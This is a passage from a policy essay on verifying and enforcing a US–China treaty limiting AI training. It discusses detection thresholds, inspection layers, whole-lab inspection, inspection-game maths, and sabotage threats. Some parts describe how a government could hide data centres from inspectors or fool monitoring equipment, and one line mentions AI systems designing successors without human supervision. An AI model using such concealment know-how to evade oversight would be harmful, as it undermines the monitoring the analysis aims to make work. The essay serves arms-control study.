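A little over five years from now, the hidden data centre with 1,000 chips could do the job. About nine years from now, the 16 chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites would be enough. These estimates assume today's chips, and better ones would bring the dates forward.

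The first table does not show this reason for setting a low limit. If danger begins at 10^27, a limit of 10^24 is less strict than it looks, because a threefold annual improvement would close the gap in about six years. A treaty that set its limit just below the danger point would be out of date within months. Negotiators could also lower the limit every year, but each cut would extend the rules to smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten expects that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other will no longer be able to make such deals, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

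A treaty could slow this by restricting research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a thousandfold improvement would take about 63 years instead of six, but progress may not slow that much. The remaining researchers might also be the ones inspectors most need to worry about, since a government running a hidden project would not be deterred by its own law.

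### The terms of the deal set the standard

Suppose the United States and China agree only to notify each other before any training run above 10^27 operations, and both continue to build better models. If China secretly uses 1,000 chips for three months, it breaks no rule, and it gains almost nothing because American companies are training models with 300 times as much compute. Even if China failed to report a run just above the threshold, the United States would probably have comparable models already or soon afterwards. The tolerant standard would be good enough, because American research would protect the United States much as thousands of surviving warheads protected each superpower from a few hidden ones.

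If both countries accepted a limit of 10^24 and stopped frontier research, the same 1,000 chips would be a serious breach, and the compliant country would have no new models to fall back on. One run might still achieve little, but if the violator used it to improve an existing frontier model, and then used that model to find better algorithms, the compliant country could face a threat similar to another country's first nuclear weapon. This treaty would need something close to the strict standard, at least for projects that continue for years.

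The sceptic's first premise is therefore true of only some AI agreements. Whether the parties are peers does not settle it either. A small country that signed the low limit would need to be watched as closely as China, since 320 chips could break the limit anywhere, but two superpowers that had agreed only to notify each other could tolerate missing much more.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could lead them to demand stricter verification than the technology itself requires. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, rightly or wrongly. If an American president believed that a single hidden training run could be decisive, the Senate would be unlikely to accept a treaty whose verification might miss one, even if Fearon is right that no AI could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent.

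Negotiators can choose terms between a simple notice rule and a complete halt. In *Plan A*, the two countries raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together during the early 2030s, and everyone can use the resulting systems. A hidden project then has to overtake rivals that are still improving and have far more chips, so a violation must be larger to matter. Larger violations are easier for inspectors to find, but raising the ceiling also brings both countries closer to the systems they feared. *Plan A* would stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and a hidden project would then again have a fixed level to overtake.

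## The inspections a strict AI standard would need

A treaty that froze frontier AI would need inspectors who could find a hidden project within a few years, and governments willing to let them look. In 2023 Baker was hopeful that such inspections would be technically feasible, provided that engineers perfected some new methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines those methods in detail.

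### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues describe two tasks for inspectors. The first is to check that the computing a country declares follows the rules, by confirming that developers trained each model the way they claim and that the model passes any tests the treaty requires. The second is to rule out undeclared computing, both in data centres the inspectors know about and in ones they don't. Nuclear inspectors similarly distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one, and in both fields completeness is harder to verify.

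Declared training is easier to check because developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors can pick an interval, repeat that stretch of training on a computer they trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals in a long run, repeating 45 randomly chosen intervals would expose the fraud about 90% of the time.

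To confirm that the chips did nothing else, inspectors compare the total computing done with the amount the declared runs needed. Suppose they estimate from power meters that a data centre's chips were busy for 95% of the month, but the declared runs would have taken only 60%. The operator then has to explain what the chips were doing for the other 35%. Neither method works for a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

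### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | Some versions are common, but chip makers would need to adopt new, openly vetted designs |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers have to build or find suitable taps and show that the traffic matches only the declared work |
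| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of how hard the chips are working | Needs tamper-proof enclosures, trusted computers for the reruns, and tests for code written to fool them |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and decide to report | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees tell inspectors | Could start with little preparation |
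| National intelligence | Spies' reports, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Governments already do this |

The chip features, taps and sensors would give the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

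Estimates suggest the engineering could take a few years or less. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, concluded on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring equipment for *Plan A* one to two years away. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, estimate a cost of several billion dollars for the first hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But these are forecasts, and the equipment has not yet been tested against a government trying to defeat it.

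Each country would also have to trust the equipment. In 2025 China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its H20 chip, as reported in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology, was sceptical because the accusation contained so little detail. But even an unfounded suspicion would make it hard for China to rely on security features designed by an American company, and the United States would presumably have the same difficulty with chips from Huawei. Taps and sensors have an advantage because experts from both countries could examine them before installation.

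The six layers are also limited because Baker and colleagues designed them for uses of thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The layers would therefore suit a treaty on frontier-scale runs much better than they would suit MIRI's.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would probably start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper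 bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had found the buildings that house the chips in only 15% of cases, though it had looked just for large sites. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* showed that company announcements and permits are not enough on their own either.

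Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment is the best sign of a large data centre from above and is hard to hide. Smaller sites need less cooling equipment. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes alongside the amount of training each site could do, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

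| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in 90 days | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or big chillers, which are unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

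Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. In tests it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit of detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they acknowledge that this estimate rests on a single study using public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A site just below that limit could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about two months. A 1,000-chip site would exceed the MIRI draft's limit but look like a supermarket from the air.

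Sharper images would not necessarily make small data centres easy to identify. Suppose a better program recognised every 1 MW data centre but wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand. In a country with a million buildings of about the right size and only one such data centre, it would raise about a thousand false alarms. Electricity records could also mislead inspectors, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners draw power around the clock too, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much as a 100-chip site.

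These limits apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. A government could hide one underground or inside a factory that already has heavy cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred MW, so a hidden site might not need the public grid. A government could also hide a large data centre under water, although satellites would probably notice the cable-laying ships and construction yards, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

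The limit will also get worse with time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, in five years a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need only about 1 MW of power and as much cooling equipment as a supermarket.

The US government believes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model on restricted Nvidia chips and has a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia, according to an official's account in Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026). If this is right, American intelligence has already found one large site without help from inspectors. But it did not know how DeepSeek got the chips, and the model already existed. Daley observes that a regime provides information but no warning if it catches a banned run only after someone has trained and copied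 the model.

### The chance of detection

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance that inspectors would find a secret AI data centre. The IAEA has a 90% detection goal for declared nuclear sites, but there is no equivalent for AI data centres.

The nearest substitutes are the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much computing China could divert if it began preparing a year before a deal and the United States policed the deal competently. The project estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing, as quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median, about 0.5%, would be equivalent to 1.5 million H100s by the time the deal began. That much computing could complete a run of 10^27 operations in under three weeks, though frontier runs would probably be larger by then.

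This forecast covers what China could set aside without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, but not the chance that someone would discover the project later. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten uses is therefore close to the forecasters' pessimistic case.

Two further estimates combine the chance that a covert project stays secret with the chance that it is fast enough to matter. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force a response, at around 20%. The scenario itself, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, gives one particular Chinese attempt a less than 10% chance of success. The chance of detection can't be worked out from either number. A 10% chance of success could mean that the project has a 20% chance of staying secret and, if it does,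 a 50% chance of being fast enough, or that it is certain to stay secret but has only a 10% chance of being fast enough.

Human sources may be the best hope of finding small sites. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 1% chance per year of telling somebody, there is about an 87% chance each year that at least one will. That falls to 18% if the project has a staff of only 20, or if the government keeps all 200 but chooses people a tenth as likely to talk. Inspectors need a 28% yearly chance of detecting a project that is eight years from a decisive system. A large, ordinary workforce would easily give them that, but a small or carefully chosen one would not.

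Several sources together could do better. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 54% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 90%. But the chances may not be independent, because a government that housed loyal officers in a remote compound would weaken all three sources at once.

### What inspectors would learn

An inspection method works only if governments allow it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who also developed the theory of superpower collusion over the NPT, argue, in Daley's summary, that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if a state can safely give its rival enough access to reassure it.

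Missile silos were fairly easy to verify because satellites could count them without exposing much else. Verification is harder when banned and permitted work go on in the same building, because inspectors need to see more to be sure that no banned work is happening, and the host has more to lose from letting them see it.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace this difference to how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy. A missile silo is a large, fixed structure with an obvious purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold many commercial secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, although Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defence research also played a part.

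Daley places AI computing between missile silos and fermenters. A large training cluster is conspicuous and depends on a few suppliers, but it may run commercial products one day and intelligence analysis the next. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and what they were doing. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and how its best company trains models.

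### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. The trouble develops in five steps:

1. Monitoring data reveal more than compliance. Regular reports of chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, for example, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.
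2. The inspected country, fearing this, restricts what it hands over.
3. With less data, the other country is less sure that its rival is complying.
4. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. They have room to do so because, as Gallagher argued about nuclear testing, science alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.
5. A stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear of spying.

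As AI improves, better analysis makes hidden training runs easier to find, but it also helps monitors infer secrets from harmless-looking data. More efficient training also casts doubt on the compute threshold, because a run below it may produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

Each step is plausible, but the loop would stop only if the effect were weak enough, and Daley has no evidence of its strength. If each demand for access led to another half as large, the total would level off at twice the original demand, but if each were as large as the last, the two governments would never settle. Reciprocity should slow the loop. Nitze did not want Soviet inspectors to have the right to go anywhere in the United States, so Washington had a reason not to demand that right in the Soviet Union.

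Inspections can also be designed to reveal less. At Votkinsk, the Americans measured missiles inside their canisters and never entered the factory. Daley proposes a similar approach for AI, which he calls "filterability". Monitors would receive only the information they need to judge compliance, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown ways to limit leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement when one side is a hostile government.

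He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, so that they argue from shared results. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 used many of its ideas. That work took two decades, but Daley thinks governments would have to move much faster on AI.

### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja say they think the search for discreet technology is unnecessary. They propose "whole-lab inspection", under which American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. The inspectors would have unrestricted but read-only access. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip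 use.

Choussat and Khoja argue that these inspections would be quick to set up because AI companies already monitor themselves closely. Many record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and all keep logs of experiments. Inspectors would need the same access as a company's security chief, and could use AI systems to search the records for anything suspicious.

This approach has an advantage over counting chips because inspectors could enforce rules that have little to do with the size of a training run. They could check whether AI systems were designing their successors without human supervision, or whether further training was making a model better at hacking. By reading a company's work logs, they might also notice experiments that use too few chips for satellites or power meters to detect. Scher has listed 28 methods for checking limits on research, but has ranked them only informally,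 so it is unclear how much each would add.

The main weakness is that the inspected company keeps the logs. A government could move the forbidden work to another building, and the company's records would show no violation. To prevent this, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that each country declares, then check satellite images and electricity use. This would work well for new chips, because few factories make them, but less well for the million or so existing chips that may be impossible to trace.

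They also find the Cold War precedent too reassuring. American and Soviet inspectors entered the other country's military bases to count weapons, but they did not read missile designers' correspondence. Inspecting a whole AI lab would give a rival far more access than the superpowers ever gave each other.

### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies would lose little, because states can already steal their secrets. Employees change jobs and publish research, foreign governments can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can break into the companies' computers.

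The White House has accused China of extracting American AI technology on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping model weights from foreign governments would take a level of security that has never existed. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, since it wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors.

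But distillation is also evidence that important secrets have not leaked. It copies some of what a model can do without revealing the model's weights or how its developer trained it. A company that already had the weights and training methods would have much less need to collect the model's answers. The White House also promised to warn companies of attacks and help them coordinate their defences, which suggests it thinks they still have something to protect.

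*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares three ways of handling research during a slowdown and gives rough guesses of how much of the resulting progress a covert project could use under each. These estimates suggest that openness makes a large difference.

| Arrangement | Progress that a covert project could use | Safety information that reaches the public and governments |
|---|---|---|
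| Companies publish their training code and algorithms but protect their model weights | 38% | 90% |
| Auditors work in long-term isolation and send out agreed safety findings | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors work in long-term isolation and send out only an occasional yes or no | 7% | 0% |

These figures are one person's judgement, but they illustrate a drawback of inspection that Choussat and Khoja overlook. The inspectors they propose would presumably go home in the evening and report to their governments, so the figure for leaks might be closer to 38% than to 7%. Anything the inspectors learned could help a hidden project in their own country, which is what the treaty exists to prevent. If it did, inspection would make violations outside companies more dangerous, even though it would make those inside companies easier to detect.

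Inspectors would also learn things that a thief might not, such as which machines a company depends on and how its staff respond when something breaks. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a country that is refused access could fall back on export controls or sabotage, including cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. An inspector's knowledge would be very useful for planning such an attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, which remains even though some trade secrets already leak.

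### Classified sites

Choussat and Khoja propose inspecting companies, but they do not discuss military and intelligence computing sites, which neither government is likely to open to inspectors. President Johnson's 1967 offer to accept safeguards on US nuclear activities similarly excluded those with national security significance.

The exclusion mattered little then because the United States was allowed to make bombs anyway. It could matter a great deal in an AI treaty with equal limits. Suppose each country may keep 300,000 H100s at classified sites for intelligence work, nearly enough for a frontier training run in 90 days. The other side could learn from chip records that these chips exist, but without access it could not tell whether they were analysing satellite pictures or training a banned model.

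The two countries could agree to keep the number of classified chips small and to limit how fast those chips exchange data. The speed limit would make the chips much less useful for large training runs but still allow many smaller jobs. Inspectors would have to confirm both limits without learning what the chips were for, so they would need the discreet equipment that whole-lab inspection was meant to avoid. Both countries also have classified sites they would want to protect, which weakens the argument that refusing access is itself grounds for pressure, as it is with a suspected nuclear plant.

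### Would China admit inspectors?

Chatham House, a British think tank, says that China "cannot accept" verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If so, whole-lab inspection is impossible, and so are many less intrusive schemes. But Chatham House offers no evidence for this, and China's record is mixed. China has accepted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of its best model for anyone to download. Training methods and military uses are probably more sensitive than weights. Some of the taps and sensors that Baker and colleagues describe could check a training run without showing inspectors the model, so China could accept those even if it rejected whole-lab inspection.

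The United States might be just as reluctant. Chatham House thinks it has no incentive to limit its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate the industry at home. The United States also rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial secrets. With AI, American companies would be admitting inspectors from China, the country they most suspect of stealing their work.

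Both governments could change their minds after a disaster. Chatham House expects that serious international rules may come only in response to a crisis, and Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate fairly quickly. If a crisis came before the taps and sensors were ready, people would have to do most of the checking for the first year or two. Whole-lab inspection would be most useful then, and governments might tolerate it more easily as a temporary measure.

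## Enforcement against a rival of equal power

If American inspectors found a hidden AI project in China, or Chinese inspectors found one in the United States, what could the inspectors' government do about it? Fred Iklé asked the same question about nuclear testing in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", which critics of the INF Treaty later quoted. He warned that a violator might expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

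Iklé had listed the possible reactions a year earlier in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé was pessimistic about most of them. World opinion would do a violator little harm because the public forgets quickly. Sanctions would worry cautious governments more than reckless ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect other interests.

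That left military measures, which Iklé divided into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the treaty, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that. Restorative measures are a weak deterrent, because a violator who escapes detection gets ahead and one who is caught only loses the treaty. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures deter better, but they also subject the injured country to higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race.

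### How likely must detection be?

Game theorists have turned Iklé's question into a calculation. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of "inspection games" in the early 1960s, according to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. In the simplest version, a government that complies gets 0. If it cheats, it gains B when inspectors miss the violation and loses L when they detect it. If the detection probability is p, cheating is worth on average

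(1 − p)B − pL

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, so deterrence requires

p ≥ B / (B + L)

For example, if B is 10 and L is 90, a 10% chance of detection is enough, because a 90% chance of gaining 10 balances a 10% chance of losing 90. If the only response is restorative, L is 0 and detection has to be certain.

The formula assumes that a detected violator keeps nothing. But if inspectors find an AI project late, the government may already have a trained model and copies of it. Suppose it keeps a share k of the gain. Deterrence then requires

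p ≥ B / (B(1 − k) + L)

| B (gain if undetected) | L (loss if detected) | Detection needed if the violator keeps nothing | Detection needed if it keeps half (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | Impossible (164%) |

In the last case, no inspection system could deter the government from a violation. Even if detection were certain, the government would keep 45 and lose 10 to the penalty, for a net gain of 35.

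In general, deterrence fails at any detection rate once the gain a violator keeps after being caught (kB) exceeds the loss from being caught (L). With B at 90 and L at 10, it fails if the violator keeps more than 11% of the gain. If the gain builds up evenly over a year, inspectors have about 41 days to detect the violation. They have much longer if the project is worth little until it produces a decisive system several years later. Avenhaus also models gains that grow until detection, and *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) studies treaties with a "critical time", after which detection comes too late.

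If a government expects to lose F by complying, the detection probability needed to deter it from cheating rises to (B + F) / (B + L). Avenhaus considers one source of such losses, false alarms. With B and L both at 10, a 20% chance of losing 5 to a false accusation makes F equal to 1 and raises the requirement from 50% to 55%. Suspicion of the other side can raise the requirement more. Baker points out that weak verification tempts states to cheat first in case their rival is already cheating. If that risk makes a government expect to lose 5 by complying, the requirement is 75%.

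The game also shows why inspectors should commit to a strategy in advance. If everyone seems to be complying, inspectors are tempted to save money by checking less, which makes cheating attractive again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that when an inspector can make this commitment, the other side complies as long as inspections remain. A treaty with a fixed number of inspections a year could therefore be vulnerable to cheating after the year's last inspection.

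These results depend on strong assumptions. The model treats a government as a single person who knows the odds, puts gains and losses on one scale and cares only about the average outcome. Real leaders may avoid a gamble that is favorable on average, or take a bad one because they think they are about to lose anyway. The model also assumes that punishment always follows detection. If B and L are both 10 and the injured country responds only half the time, even certain detection is only just enough to deter cheating.

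### Punishing weaker states

Under the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the last resort for enforcement is the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its five permanent members are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and each can veto such a decision. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, called enforcement the main weakness of the nonproliferation regime, because the Council struggles to agree on strong action. A violator with the support of a permanent member may escape punishment altogether.

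The record of sanctions is mixed. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought they had helped bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s, but North Korea later left the NPT and built the bomb. Writing in 2001, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored a violator's compliance without regime change. He also noticed that governments take little interest in distant violations. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea, and East Asian states did little about Iraq.

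The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, and sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal that limited it, but the deal later broke down. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

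Israel began bombing Iran without Security Council authorisation the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reminded the Board of resolutions under which an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be operating. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterward raised this to between nine months and a year. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after a second American and Israeli campaign. If it is right, the two rounds of bombing added about half a year to the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

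Other assessments have put the damage higher or lower. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a delay of "maybe a few months", while President Trump insisted the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. An analysis of satellite images reported by The Jerusalem Post found that the 2026 attacks did little new damage to enrichment plants but hit sites linked to turning uranium into a weapon.

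The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA withdrew its staff, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and an agreement to resume inspections lasted only from September to November 2025. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not inspect the site. Grossi again asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports, and Iran still refused.

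In the inspection game's terms, the strikes raised L for Iran but lowered p, because inspectors could no longer check the uranium. The strikes also led to economic harm for other countries. During the 2026 war, Iran blocked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, cutting off about a fifth of the world's oil supplies, even though it was far weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons.

### What the United States and China could do to each other

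The Security Council could not punish either the United States or China, because each would veto the attempt. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Nuclear weapons make open military action against either country far more dangerous than it was against Iran. Each country could still respond to a breach by withdrawing from the agreement, breaking the same rule itself, applying economic pressure or using sabotage.

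Withdrawal is the simplest response. The injured country leaves the treaty and resumes its own research, as the United States could do if it found a hidden Chinese project. This is Iklé's restorative measure, and the violator loses only what it had gained from the other side's restraint.

Matching the breach is a slightly stronger response, but a government may not want what the treaty bans. Roberts gives the example of biological weapons. The United States gave them up in 1969 and was not going to rebuild its arsenal just because Russia had cheated. An AI treaty could create the same problem. If Washington had signed because it feared losing control of a superintelligent system, training one in response to a Chinese breach would add to the danger.

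The collapse of a treaty into an all-out race would probably hurt China more than the United States, which has far more computing power, so the threat of one would also deter China more. L in the formula is therefore smaller for the United States, and inspectors would need a higher detection probability there than in China. Daley makes the related point that a country that expects its lead to be lasting and decisive has little reason to join a treaty and accept monitoring.

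Cutting off chip supplies would punish China only to the extent that it still depends on them, and Washington already withholds its best chips. A treaty could strengthen the threat by letting China buy better chips for as long as it complied. But China would keep the chips already delivered, which could make a hidden project faster and so increase B. China could similarly threaten to cut off rare earths to the United States.

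NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* compares four historical violations. One of them, the Krasnoyarsk radar, is a precedent for diplomatic pressure between equals. In inspection-game terms, however, the case was unusually favourable. B was small because the radar had little military value, and k was close to zero because the radar was unfinished. Moscow also had something to lose because it wanted START.

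Other countries could join sanctions, but they would have to believe the accusation. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration had similar trouble justifying its bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. A charge about a hidden data centre might rest on secret intelligence, as the American charge about Russia's 9M729 missile did. And a government that can't punish a violation may prefer to keep quiet about it, since a publicly known violation that goes unpunished encourages others.

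Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, starting with measures such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Small penalties are more credible because they do less harm to the country imposing them. They would work for a late declaration or a blocked inspector, but they would do little to deter a government that thought it was about to win a decisive advantage.

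### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the plan that would enlist China against terrorists, also relies on each country's threat to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. An attacker could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two countries are already in roughly this position, without needing a treaty.

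In the inspection game, sabotage mainly reduces k, the share of the gain that a detected violator keeps. With B at 90 and L at 10, that share has to stay below about 11% to deter a violation. If an attack either wipes out the gain or fails completely, it must succeed at least 89% of the time, even when detection is certain. With a 95% success rate, the chance of detecting the project would still have to be at least 94%. Sabotage can't replace verification, because a state has to find a project before it can attack it.

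AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees, and adds that sabotage may not stop a project and that leaders facing such high stakes and uncertainty could quickly change their minds about whether to attack or to race. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical.

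It seems right to doubt that sabotage would stop a project. An attack that crashes a training run may destroy only the work done since the developers last saved the model's weights. To do lasting harm, the attacker would have to destroy the chips or secretly corrupt the saved weights. Iran's nuclear programme survived two bombing campaigns, and software is easier to move than centrifuges.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to mutual threats, since they would slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up. But it warns that if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

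An American threat to strike a Chinese data centre may not be credible. Suppose the president thinks a hidden project has a 5% chance of giving China a decisive advantage, and regards that outcome as half as bad as nuclear war. Even if a strike were certain to stop the project, it would make sense only if it carried less than a 2.5% risk of nuclear war. Chinese leaders could make the same calculation and conclude that the president was bluffing. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the members of an AI agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was discussing countries outside the agreement, and the threat is much easier to believe against a country without nuclear weapons.

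Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that threats of sabotage will therefore appear whether or not anyone plans for them, and that governments should try to make them stable. MIRI accepts that states would not stay passive. But even if a country would probably attack, the attack might not work, and its rival might not expect it to.

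Sabotage could also damage the treaty it was meant to enforce. After an attack, the victim would have good reason to expel foreign inspectors, as Iran's refusal to readmit the IAEA suggests. The attacker would then know less about any other projects the victim was hiding.

### Why cheating might still not pay

The pessimistic result comes from combining a large B with a small L. Both numbers could be more favourable in an AI agreement.

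B is smaller if the hidden project might escape its builders' control. Suppose success is worth 90 to the violator, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs it 500. On average the project is then worth

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31

L is larger if the treaty itself is worth keeping. Suppose the other side's restraint and the trade that comes with it are worth 5 a year to the violator, whose leaders discount the future at 10% a year. If those benefits would continue indefinitely, they are worth 5 / 0.1 = 50 today. If the treaty ends when inspectors detect a violation, L rises from 10 to 60. The table gives the detection probability needed when late discovery lets the violator keep half of B.

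| Case | B | L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | Impossible |
| Risk of losing control | 31 | 10 | Impossible |
| A treaty worth keeping | 90 | 60 | 86% |
| Both | 31 | 60 | 41% |

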